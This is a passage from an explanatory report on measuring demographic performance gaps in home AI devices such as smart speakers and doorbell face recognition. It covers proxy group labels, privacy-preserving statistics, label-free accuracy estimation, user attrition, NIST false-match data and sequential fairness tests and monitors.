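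The calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a group. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the counterexample of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. They also cite evidence that the method works less well for younger people. A more basic problem for smart speakers is that the name belongs to the account holder, so a lodger's commands would count towards the landlord's inferred group. The calculation also would not include a resident's age, first language or speech impairment. Platforms also infer demographic labels from what people do, but *Echoes of Privacy* (2024) found that Google's labels were less accurate when based on voice queries than when based on web use.

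Voice clusters follow the speaker instead of the account, so they are the only method in the table that could pick out a grandmother or a frequent guest without anyone filling in a form. However, the voice embeddings may be worse for some groups. *VIPBench* (2026) compared eleven voice models with people's judgements of how similar two voices sound. The speakers were divided into five groups by social background and pronunciation, and agreement was lowest for the same group in ten of the eleven models. Each group had only 20 speakers, too few for a firm conclusion, but if the pattern holds, clusters may mix up the very voices an auditor needs to separate.

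### Measuring gaps without collecting individual labels

In *federated statistics*, each device computes its own counts, and the manufacturer receives only totals. *Differential privacy* adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person from what the manufacturer receives. A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) means more noise and more privacy.

The simplest version is *randomised response*. A device that knows its user belongs to Group A reports the true group with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the other group otherwise. At ε = 1.86 the report is correct about 87% of the time, so anyone whose answer leaks can plausibly deny it. The noisy report is in effect a proxy for the true group, but its error rate is known exactly and chance alone decides who gets the wrong label, so the condition behind the formula holds. With two groups of equal size, p and q are both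 about 0.87, and a true gap of 10 points appears as about 7.3, which the manufacturer can safely correct.

The price is the number of devices. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, designed methods that randomise both the group and the performance score, because a poor score could itself give away the group. They calculated how many devices a company needs for the measured gap to be close to the true one with 99% probability:

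| Largest error in the gap | Devices at ε = 1.86 | Devices at ε = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 percentage point | 10 million | 100 million |

These are cautious upper limits, and the researchers found smaller errors in a simulation with real performance data. Amazon or Apple might reach 10 million devices, but a small maker of care robots could not. The error also grows quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of users, so the method would work much better for comparing men and women than for comparisons involving people with a rare speech disorder.

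At LinkedIn, the fairness team holds the group probabilities and the product teams hold the performance data. Both encrypt their records, match them without revealing whose they are, and calculate the group results in encrypted form, so that only the totals become readable. The company also randomly changes 5.26% of members' own answers before using them, and lets members opt out. These measures keep staff from learning an individual's race, but they don't correct errors in inferring race from names and addresses, so those errors still affect the results.

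Apple has used differentially private federated statistics in a consumer product, although not one for the home. In 2022 it let iPhone users in some US states store an identity card on their phones. At the end of the set-up, Apple asked them whether they would share details such as their age range and sex, so that it could check whether the process failed more often for some groups. Sharing was optional, users could withdraw at any time, and Apple kept the data for 90 days. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, including Apple, and civil society groups, describes the scheme in *Eyes Off My Data*, along with the views of outside experts it consulted.

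The experts welcomed the short retention period but thought that privacy protection was not enough on its own. According to Partnership on AI, a company still has to define fairness, choose the right categories and plan how to use the results before it asks anyone for sensitive information. For example, a form that offers only "man" and "woman" mislabels a non-binary person, however well the company encrypts the answer.

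For a smart speaker, combining methods may be most practical. A manufacturer could recruit a panel of several thousand households in which every resident agrees to state their age and other relevant traits, and to confirm for a few weeks who gave each command. The manufacturer could then measure how often voice profiles confuse siblings and what p and q are for any proxy. It could also test the proviso directly, by checking whether the success rate among people of the same true group is the same across proxy groups. Volunteers may differ from other customers, as LinkedIn's did, so the manufacturer would have to recruit actively among the households least likely to sign up. Xin and colleagues favour leaving such data with a trusted third party, which could link it to a company's results without giving the company anyone's answers.

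## Errors, lost users and bystanders that logs miss

A manufacturer that can tell who gave every command still has to find out which commands failed, because its logs normally hold no reference labels. Users' next actions seldom show whether a command failed. Someone who asked for a fifteen-minute timer and got fifty minutes may set a second timer on the oven or let the rice burn, and the logs record neither. They do record a cancelled timer, but people also cancel correct timers when dinner is ready early. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, use the term "silent failure" for a decline in accuracy that nobody can observe directly while a system is in use.

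### Substitutes for the correct answer

In place of reference labels, a manufacturer can use human transcripts, the model's own confidence, repeated commands, complaints or the verdict of another AI model. Apart from confidence, each of these sorts commands into failures and successes, and its effect on a gap depends on two rates. Let f be a group's true failure rate, s the share of its failures that the substitute detects, and u the share of its successes that the substitute wrongly counts as failures. Then

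measured failure rate = s × f + u × (1 − f)

If s and u are the same for both groups, the measured gap is (s − u) times the true gap, so it is smaller but has the same direction as long as s is larger than u. If s or u differs between groups, the measured gap can disappear, reverse or show up where no true gap exists. The figures in the table are invented.

| Substitute | Failures detected (A / B) | Successes wrongly counted as failures (A / B) | True failure rate (A / B) | Measured failure rate (A / B) |
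|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts | 100% / 100% | 2% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 11.8% / 19% |
| Repeated commands | 80% / 40% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 20% | 8% / 8% |
| Complaints | 2% / 0.5% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 20% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| Another AI model | 90% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 20% | 9% / 10% |

Human transcripts come closest to a true reference label. In the Alexa study, though, transcribers disagreed more often about speech from the groups that the recogniser served badly, so they probably make more mistakes with it. In the table, such mistakes make a device that serves both groups equally well appear to have a 7-point gap. Even a perfect transcript does not always show what the user wanted, since "turn off the light" could refer to any of three lamps.

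The model already produces a confidence score for every command. These scores are a good guide to accuracy only if they are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of outputs with 80% confidence are correct. According to Zafar and colleagues, an estimate based on confidence can be reliable with good calibration and a large enough sample, but it cannot identify the group responsible for a decline. Calibration across all users also does not guarantee calibration within each group. Suppose a recogniser's average confidence is 85% for each of two equal-sized groups, but it is right for 92% of Group A's commands and 78% of Group B's. Its average confidence matches its overall accuracy of 85% but does not reveal the 14-point gap between the groups.

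A command repeated within a few seconds often means that the first attempt failed. But some people try three times, others give up, and a child may ask a parent to say it instead, so that the second attempt is logged under the parent's voice profile. Rephrased commands are harder to find, because the software has to recognise that two different transcripts are the same request. If the device transcribes both wrongly, the software will probably miss the match, so matching is likely to work worst for the people whose speech the device understands least.

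Complaints are much rarer than failures, and people can only complain about errors they notice. In the table, the device fails Group B twice as often as Group A, but Group B makes half as many complaints per command. Complaints are still useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count.

The last substitute is another AI model. A language model that reads only the log cannot catch the fifty-minute timer, because the transcript and the action agree. A second speech model that listens to the recording might catch it, unless it mishears the same word. Two recognisers trained on similar speech are likely to struggle with similar voices, so the second may approve many of the first one's errors for the worse-served group. In the table, this shrinks the measured gap from 10 points to 1. A more capable model makes fewer such errors, but the manufacturer still has to check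 whether the remaining ones are spread evenly across groups.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Another approach is to label some data before release and use it to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that this is impossible without assumptions about what has changed. The old labelled data and the new inputs determine the new accuracy only if they also determine how the correct answer now depends on the input, so no single method works for every kind of change.

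The timer example shows why. Suppose testers label 100 timer commands, 50 for fifteen minutes and 50 for fifty. The recogniser gets every "fifty" right but transcribes 10 of the "fifteen" commands as "fifty", so it is right 90% of the time and 60% of its outputs are "fifty". A year later, only 36% of the outputs in the unlabelled logs are "fifty".

If each output is as trustworthy as before, "fifteen" is always right and "fifty" is right five times out of six, so accuracy is 94%. This is *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the correct answers does not. Alternatively, people may be asking for fifty minutes less often, while the recogniser still mishears a fifth of the requests for fifteen. This is *label shift*, in which the mix of correct answers changes but requests for each answer still sound the same. Requests for fifty would then make up 20% of the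 total and accuracy would be 84%, but the logs would be identical to those in the first case.

Most methods deal with this by assuming covariate shift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). The best known is *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to labelled examples of a kind that has become more common. Suppose a speaker carried out 95% of the labelled commands from quiet rooms and 70% of those from rooms with a television on. If 80% of the labelled commands came from quiet rooms, the average success rate was 90%. If half of the new commands come from rooms with a television on, the labelled commands from such rooms get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimated success rate then falls to 82.5%.

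Other methods need different information. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists one that requires users to say roughly which features have changed, one that requires access to the model's internals, and one that assumes the new mix of correct answers is known. The paper's own method allows the mix of correct answers and a few features to change together. A manufacturer probably has access to the model's internals, but an outside auditor usually does not.

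Covariate shift is a risky assumption when comparing groups. If most of the labelled recordings come from Group A, weighting them to resemble Group B's assumes that a given sound has the same correct transcript whoever makes it. But the same vowel can belong to different words in different accents. The estimate for Group B would then be too optimistic, and the method's results would not reveal the error.

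Without labels, a company can still monitor statistical parity, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines using outputs alone. But statistical parity can miss a gap in equal opportunity, as the earlier smart-speaker example shows.

Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several warning signs. Their system flags the need for an audit when the inputs change, the estimated accuracy falls, or the features that drive the predictions change. They tested it on credit, criminal justice and consumer spending data, not data from homes, and mostly by adding artificial noise. One common check, the importance of each feature in individual predictions, stayed stable while false positives rose sharply for protected groups. A test that examined one feature at a time also missed a subtle change in people's ages that raised the false positive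 rate. Combining the checks makes missing a problem less likely, though each added check can also raise false alarms.

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

A few reliable labels can do much of what these methods attempt, with weaker assumptions. Suppose a second AI model judges 100,000 recordings from each group and reports failure rates of 9% for Group A and 10% for Group B, as in the table. People then check 500 randomly chosen recordings from each group. They find 5 failures that the model missed in Group A's sample and 50 in Group B's. The correction is

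corrected rate = model's rate in all recordings + (people's rate − model's rate in the checked sample)

This gives 9% + 1% = 10% for Group A and 10% + 10% = 20% for Group B, so the 10-point gap reappears. The AI model can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the random sample measures its bias in each group. However, any mistakes the people make remain in the result.

The 500 labels alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but the other recordings make it more precise. For Group A, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from more than 4,000 labels alone, while for Group B it is only as precise as one from about 900, because the model and the people disagree more often. The method therefore helps least with the group for which the AI model is least accurate, so a manufacturer should check more of that group's recordings.

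*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a more flexible version for medical data. Within each group, the method uses the labelled cases to estimate how the correct answer relates to the audited model's score and to other facts about the person. It then predicts the answers for the unlabelled cases and calculates the gap from those predictions. If the prediction formula includes the score and the final decision, the estimate approaches the true gap as the sample grows, even if the formula is otherwise wrong.

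The method was used to audit a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. Compared with using the labels alone, it reduced the variance of the estimated gap between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, so it could reach the same precision with 43.5% fewer labels. The audit found no statistically significant gap.

An older method makes a stronger assumption, that the scores and the correct answers have a particular mathematical relationship. When this assumption was false in the same simulations, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because more labels narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

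Gao and Gronsbell's method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample, either overall or within each group, which is difficult to get from home devices. If staff can listen only to recordings from customers who have agreed to it, the sample includes only those customers, who may trust the device because it works well for them. The method also becomes less reliable when the smallest group has only about 40 labels.

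### Lost users

All these methods examine commands people gave, but someone who has stopped using the device gives none. People are more likely to stop if the device works badly for them. In the following example, everyone gives the same number of commands. The device carries out 90% of Group A's commands. Half of Group B gets the same success rate, and the other half gets 60%.

| | Users at first | Success rate at first | Users a year later | Success rate a year later |
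|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 90% |
| Group B, better-served half | 500 | 90% | 500 | 90% |
| Group B, worse-served half | 500 | 60% | 0 | none |
| Group B overall | 1,000 | 75% | 500 | 90% |
| All users | 2,000 | 82.5% | 1,500 | 90% |

The log no longer shows the 15-point gap, although the device is no better for anyone. The overall success rate has risen by 7.5 points, and a product team could easily credit its latest update. An update that fixed the device for the worse-served half would produce the same success rates, so the team can tell the two cases apart only by the number of users.

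This can happen even if people do not stop completely. If the worse-served half gave only a quarter as many commands as before, Group B's success rate would be 84% and the gap 6 points. Some may keep using the device but give up on the requests that fail, such as songs with foreign titles, and ask only for timers and the weather. That would raise their success rate even though they get less out of the device.

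A manufacturer can reduce the problem by following a fixed set of users from their first week and keeping each person's last measured success rate in the calculation after they leave. In the example, the gap would stay at 15 points. The manufacturer can also compare the share of each group that leaves, which would be 50% of Group B and none of Group A. People also leave for other reasons, such as price or a house move, so a difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove that errors caused it.

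Both remedies require measuring each person separately. If a grandmother whom the kitchen speaker often misunderstands stops talking to it while the rest of her family keeps using it, the account remains active and its success rate goes up. Neither remedy covers people who tried a relative's device, found that it did not understand them, and never bought one.

### Bystanders at the door

A bystander can be missing from the statistics from the start. Suppose a doorbell camera announces a courier as the owner's neighbour. The log records a confident match, just as it would for a correct one. The courier has no account, cannot see the notification and may never learn of the error. The neighbour may not learn that the log records a visit they never made. The owner might correct the name in the app, but only after noticing the mistake. Owners notice mistakes about friends more easily than about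 strangers, so their corrections are poor evidence of how often the system misidentifies couriers.

Couriers, who cannot give feedback, are also exposed to only one of the two basic errors, the false match. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out that if a person is not on the list, any match the system returns must be false. It cites a NIST report which found that, in searches against a list, differences between demographic groups are much larger for false matches than for missed ones, potentially by a factor of 10 or 100.

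For household members, the main error is that the system fails to recognise them, and children are the hardest to recognise as they grow. *Face Recognition*, a June NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), reports that a 2024 algorithm failed to recognise 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men ten years after they were first photographed as young teenagers. A family that labels a child's face only once may later get stranger alerts about the same child as a teenager, but someone in the home can see the alert and relabel the face.

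### NIST's results by demographic group

NIST tests face-recognition algorithms that developers submit. Grother gives false match rates for one from March 2023, with the same threshold for everyone and comparisons between people of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
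| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. Such gaps vary greatly between algorithms. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, which suggests that training data matter. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause, and reports that false matches occur even with pristine images.

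NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025, updated in December) describes a test of searches of a whole list, with photos of about 350,000 people on the list and 858,098 search photos. Its examples include false alarm rates about 200 times higher for East Asian women and about 19 times higher for West African women than for European women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

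The number of false matches also depends on who is on the list. In an invented example from Grother, a list contains 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, with false match rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million respectively, and no false matches between the groups. A thousand searches for people from each group produce about 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. The first group makes up a fifth of the list but receives 96% of the false matches.

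The same reasoning applies to a front door. Suppose a family has labelled six faces, two of them daughters from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 200, and false matches with the other four are negligible. A young female courier from the daughters' group would have about a 1% chance of being announced as one of them. For a young Polish man at a house with two labelled men from his group, the chance would be about 1 in 8,000. Couriers who resemble the residents are therefore most likely to be misidentified as one of them, and a company that averaged over all visitors would hardly notice.

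These calculations show how a gap could arise, but they do not predict any doorbell's error rates. NIST warns that its list results do not generalise to other lists, because they depend partly on how many people from each group are enrolled. An attendant took the search photos with a dedicated camera, in good light, and all the subjects were adults without glasses. NIST also used country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, so its groups are more uniform than those in most cities. A doorbell may also run a different algorithm with a different threshold.

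A doorbell camera is also fixed at one height and often faces the sun or a dark street. According to NIST, missed matches increase when dark or fair skin is poorly exposed and when the camera is at the wrong height for very tall or short people. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) found that well-matched lighting reduced the accuracy gap between demographic groups by about 30–58%. It recommends this for controlled settings such as passport photos, but the lighting at a front door can't be adjusted for each visitor.

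Researchers disagree about how poor images affect false matches. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in lists of 167. Missed matches increased with blur and low resolution, and the gaps between groups widened. Women and Black people generally had higher error rates. But false matches were most common when the images were close to their original quality. This result contradicts the paper's discussion, where the researchers write that both kinds of error increase as images get worse.

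*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found the opposite, that blur and low resolution significantly increased false matches. Under those conditions, the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African Americans and Caucasians. Grother likewise warns that very low resolution and turned heads can increase false matches. The results may differ because the studies used different algorithms, or because Cuellar and colleagues processed images even when the software could not detect a face. The evidence consistently shows that poor footage increases missed matches, but its effect on false matches has to be measured for each product.

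NIST's video test is closer to doorbell footage, since the software can choose among many frames of a moving person. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) report in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* that the best algorithms missed between 0% and 20% of people across six sets of videos, compared with 9% to 62% in 2015. They don't break the results down by demographic group.

A manufacturer could fill this gap by paying people from known groups to approach test doorbells at different times of day. The testers would know who was at the door, so every visit would have a reference label. Collecting labels from real visitors would mean analysing their faces without their consent, the practice at issue in the lawsuits over doorbell face recognition.

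### What local processing and deletion remove

Processing data inside the home and deleting recordings both protect privacy but limit what a manufacturer can check. The table compares three possible designs.

| Design | What the manufacturer can still check | What it can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and logs kept in the cloud | Transcripts, confidence, repeats, complaints and another model's verdicts | Commands that never reached the cloud, such as those after a missed wake word |
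| Recordings deleted after 30 days, logs kept | The same for the past 30 days, and confidence, repeats and complaints before that | What people said in older commands |
| Processing at home, only totals sent | Totals for confidence and repeats, and complaints | Whether those totals reflect real errors |

Under the third design, devices can still count how often people repeat themselves. But nobody at the company can listen to a sample to find out whether people in Group B repeat themselves less because the device works or because they give up. The company could learn this from a panel of consenting households, like the one suggested for checking proxies, and use the results to correct the totals for everyone else.

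Deleting data mainly makes it harder to answer questions that arise later. If a company discovers in October that its speaker struggles with one accent, it can replay old recordings through each earlier version of the recogniser to find out when the problem began. Without those recordings, it has only the old outputs and can't tell which were right. Similarly, a company that deletes footage after 30 days can't use it to check a complaint about a visitor misnamed two months earlier.

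Users can also distort the measured gap between groups by deleting recordings. Suppose the manufacturer holds 1,000 recordings from each group, with 100 failures in Group A and 200 in Group B. If people in Group B delete half of their recordings of failures, perhaps because the device had picked up a private conversation, 100 failures remain among 900 recordings. Group B's failure rate falls from 20% to about 11%, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 1. Deleting all recordings on a fixed schedule would avoid this distortion because it removes successes and failures alike.

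## How much data it takes to establish a gap

Even with perfect labels and a known group for every command, a manufacturer sees only a sample. Two groups that a device serves equally well will rarely have exactly the same success rate in any one month, so an auditor has to separate real gaps from chance differences. Auditors usually use a significance test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, they call the gap real if that probability is below 5%, which means that when there is no gap, one test in twenty raises a false alarm.

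### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

The 5% limit holds for a single test on an amount of data that the auditor chose in advance, but monitoring means testing repeatedly. Suppose a smart speaker serves two groups equally well and the company tests for a gap every week for a year. If each test uses only that week's commands, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If each test uses all commands so far, successive results are similar, which lowers the chance to about 32%. This chance keeps rising with more tests, so a company that never stops testing will eventually get a false alarm.

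Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, saw this effect when they ran an ordinary test after every batch of results from credit, census and health insurance data. In the few cases where this routine found a real gap sooner than their own method, its false-alarm rate was above 50%. A company can keep the total false-alarm rate below 5% by halving the limit with each batch, to 2.5%, then 1.25% and so on. But by the tenth batch the limit is about 0.005%, so the test is unlikely to detect a modest gap that emerges late.

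### Betting against fairness

Chugg and colleagues propose an *anytime-valid test*, a statistical test whose false-alarm limit holds however often the auditor checks the data. It works like a series of bets by someone who doubts that the device is fair. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and takes one command from each group at a time. Y0 is 1 if the device carried out Group A's command and 0 if it did not, and Y1 is the same for Group B. Before seeing the outcomes, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, then multiplies the current wealth by

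payoff = 1 + λ(Y0 − Y1)

With a stake of 0.5, the wealth grows by half when Group A's command succeeds and Group B's fails. It halves when the reverse happens, and stays the same when both succeed or both fail. A negative stake is a bet that the device works better for Group B.

If the success rates are equal, Y0 − Y1 averages zero and no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. It can still grow by luck, but *Ville's inequality* caps the chance that it ever reaches 1/α at α. For α = 0.05, the target is 20. The cap holds because if many bettors each stop on reaching 20, their average wealth cannot exceed the starting value of 1, so at most one in twenty can ever reach 20. An auditor who declares a gap when the wealth reaches 20 can therefore check after every pair, for years, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

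The two groups may give commands at different rates. If Group A gives ten commands for each one from Group B, the auditor waits for Group B's next command and compares it with the average of Group A's ten. The number of bets therefore depends on the group that gives fewer commands. If the budget runs out before the auditor has declared a gap, the auditor may draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and declare a gap if the wealth is at least U/α. With α = 0.05, a final wealth of 10 would be enough half of the time. The auditor can do this only once, and must then stop collecting data.

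### From 106 pairs to 1,700

How long the wealth takes to reach 20 depends on the gap and the stake. Suppose the device carries out 95% of Group A's commands and 85% of Group B's, and all outcomes are independent. Group A's command succeeds and Group B's fails in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. With a fixed stake, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

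growth per pair = 0.1425 × ln(1 + λ) + 0.0425 × ln(1 − λ)

The best stake would be about 0.54, but Chugg and colleagues cap stakes at 0.5. At that cap, the growth is 0.0283 per pair, so the test needs about 106 pairs to reach ln(20), which is about 3.0. If Group B's success rate is 93%, the gap is a fifth as large, the best stake falls to 0.18, and the test needs about 1,700 pairs, 16 times as many.

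No auditor knows the best stake beforehand, because it depends on the very rates in question. In the actual test, the stake starts at 0, so the first pair cannot change the wealth at all. A formula then adjusts the stake after every pair, according to the differences seen so far. During this learning period the auditor bets too little, too much or on the wrong group. Chugg and colleagues give a lower limit on how fast the wealth grows with learned stakes, which makes it possible to calculate how many pairs are enough when outcomes occur at their average rates:

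| Success rates | Pairs needed with the best fixed stake | Pairs that suffice with a learned stake |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 106 | 930 |
| 94.5% and 87% | 176 | 1,500 |
| 95% and 93% | 1,700 | 13,800 |

A real test would probably finish somewhere between the two figures. The middle row shows the effect of an imperfect proxy, using the observed rates from the earlier example, in which misclassification shrank the measured gap from 10 percentage points to 7.5.

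Chugg and colleagues also prove a general bound on the expected number of pairs, where Δ is the gap and the constant is the same for every device:

expected number of pairs ≤ constant × (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α))

The bound shows that halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, while a stricter false-alarm limit increases it much less. With the best fixed stake, lowering α from 5% to 1% raises the number from 106 to only about 163. But the bound is useless for planning how many pairs to collect, because with the constants from the published proof it comes to about 103,000 pairs for a 10-point gap. A manufacturer would do better to simulate the test with its own success rates.

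An audit with a tolerance needs more data than a test for any gap at all. The auditor subtracts the tolerance from the difference in each payoff and plays two games at once, one for each direction of the gap, with a target of 40 instead of 20. With the best fixed stake, the auditor needs about 260 pairs to show that the 10-point gap exceeds a tolerance of 3 points. If the success rates are 95% and 91%, the gap is 4 points, only one above the tolerance, and the auditor needs roughly 9,500 pairs.

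### Why a household's commands count for less

These figures assume independent outcomes. Commands from one home share a router, a noisy kitchen and the same few voices, so if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. For m commands per home and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of any two of them,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

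Dividing the total number of commands by the design effect gives the number of independent commands that would carry the same information. With 1,000 homes, 50 commands each and a correlation of 0.2 between commands from the same home, the design effect is 10.8, so the 50,000 commands carry as much information as about 4,630 independent ones.

| Homes | Commands per home | Total commands | Design effect | Equivalent independent commands |
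|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 10.8 | 4,630 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 100.8 | 4,960 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 2.8 | 17,860 |

Collecting ten times as many commands from the same homes adds almost no information, while spreading the original 50,000 commands over five times as many homes nearly quadruples it. A company with millions of logged commands may therefore have much less evidence than it seems, especially about a group with few households.

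Ignoring the correlation also creates false alarms. Suppose each home belongs entirely to one group and the device serves both groups equally well. A test that treats the 50,000 commands as independent would understate the margin of error by a factor of 3.3 and falsely indicate a gap about 55% of the time, even if the company ran it only once.

The betting test has the same weakness, because a run of failures from one home makes the next failure predictable. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate the problem with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone tosses the same coin for a long stretch before switching to the other. Heads and tails balance in the long run, but a monitor designed for independent tosses will report a bias with high confidence during the first stretch.

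One remedy is to bet on homes instead of commands. Chugg and colleagues' payoff works for any values between 0 and 1, so an auditor could take one randomly chosen home from each group and compare their success rates over 50 commands, using each home only once. In the example with rates of 95% and 85%, about 70 pairs would be enough with the stake at its cap. Comparing people within a home can also help, because a child and a parent use the same router and speak over the same television, so differences between homes partly cancel out.

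### Sequential audits near a tolerance

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied how many outputs an outside auditor would need to judge whether a model's gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 percentage points. After each output, their method compares the best explanation of the results so far that has a gap above 5 points with the best one that has a gap of 5 points or less. The auditor reports a violation when the first explanation makes the results 16 times as likely as the second does, and compliance when the second makes them 4.75 times as likely as the first does. Clearing a model therefore takes less evidence than finding a violation. The audit is inconclusive if the auditor reaches neither threshold within 4,000 queries or runs out of cases first.

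The researchers borrowed these limits from a simpler kind of test and do not claim an exact false-alarm rate for them, so their method lacks the betting test's guarantee. They audited models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000 and compared men with women. The data came from a 2018 Californian census survey and from Adult, a common benchmark dataset. They ran each audit 20 times, with the cases in a different random order each time. The table shows the average number of queries for the more thoroughly trained of the two models audited on each dataset.

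| Data and criterion | True gap (points) | Decisions only | With scores | With logits | Inconclusive with decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, statistical parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 | 25% |
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 | 0% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 | 30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 2,757 | 2,512 | 80% |

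Audits took far more queries when the gap was close to the tolerance. A gap of 17.2 points took an average of about 190 queries with *decision-only access*, in which the auditor sees a system's outputs but not its scores, logs or internals. A gap of 9.2 points took an average of over 2,300, and a quarter of the audits still ended without a verdict. The averages include these unfinished audits, so they understate how many queries a verdict would take.

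Equal opportunity was harder to audit than statistical parity. It uses only cases that merit a positive output, so fewer were available. On the Adult data, the method detected the violation in only 20% of runs. A conventional audit of all 3,362 relevant cases was right every time because the researchers had calculated the true gap from those same cases. They also knew in advance which cases merited a positive output, so their query counts leave out the labelling that a smart speaker's recordings would need first.

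Seeing the model's scores or logits as well as its decisions reduced the number of queries an audit needed only in some cases. A score is the model's estimated probability, and a *logit* is the raw number from which the model calculates it. In California, logits cut the queries needed for the statistical parity audit by about 70%, while scores barely reduced them. For equal opportunity in California, scores saved many queries, but most audits with logits were inconclusive. On the Adult data, neither made much difference to the equal opportunity audit.

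An audit of scores measures the gap between the groups' average scores. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) explains how much this can differ from the gap in decisions. If one group's scores lie just below the cut-off and the other's just above it, the averages are almost equal but the two groups get opposite decisions. A quick verdict based on scores could therefore mislead an auditor who wants to know whose commands a speaker ignores. Getting thousands of outputs from a closed device is also a practical problem.

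### Monitors that show a running gap

The tests described so far end with a verdict. A *runtime monitor* updates an estimate of the gap after every new result, which is more useful for a team that wants to track the gap's size. Cano and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for these estimates. A *pointwise* interval has, say, a 95% probability of containing the true value at any one chosen moment, while a *uniform* interval has a 95% probability of containing it at all moments at once. If a monitor with pointwise intervals runs long enough, at least one interval will almost certainly miss the true value, for the same reason that weekly significance tests eventually raise a false alarm.

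The uniform promise requires wider intervals. According to Cano and colleagues' formulas, the 95% margins around one group's success rate are:

| Independent commands from the group | Pointwise margin (points) | Uniform margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±9.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | ±3.1 |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 | ±1.0 |

The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's rate. With 10,000 commands from each group, the gap's margin of error is about ±3.0 points for a pointwise interval and ±6.4 points for a uniform one. A dashboard with uniform intervals could settle whether a gap exceeds a 3-point tolerance only if the estimated gap was above about 9.4 points. These margins are cautious because the formulas allow for any success rate, and rates near 95% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%.

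Correlated results make the intervals even wider. For one type of process with hidden states, Cano and colleagues describe a monitor that multiplies the pointwise margin by three times the square root of the *mixing time*, a measure of how long the process's earlier states keep influencing later ones. A mixing time of 10 commands would widen the margin more than ninefold. The auditor also has to know an upper limit on the mixing time, and nobody appears to have published one for commands in homes.

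*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that give a pointwise or uniform interval after each observation. Each update took less than a millisecond, so computing power should not be an obstacle for a manufacturer. The paper's examples were bank loans and college admissions.

Other monitors show an estimate without an interval. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets an analyst write a fairness criterion in one line and watch the groups' rates on a live chart. Red bars mark when the gap exceeds a threshold. The researchers used it on records from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, and on content moderation decisions that online platforms report to the EU. For the Google Play Store in December 2025, the chart showed that automated systems consistently handled over 90% of the moderation decisions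 about Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, a pattern that a monthly average would have hidden.

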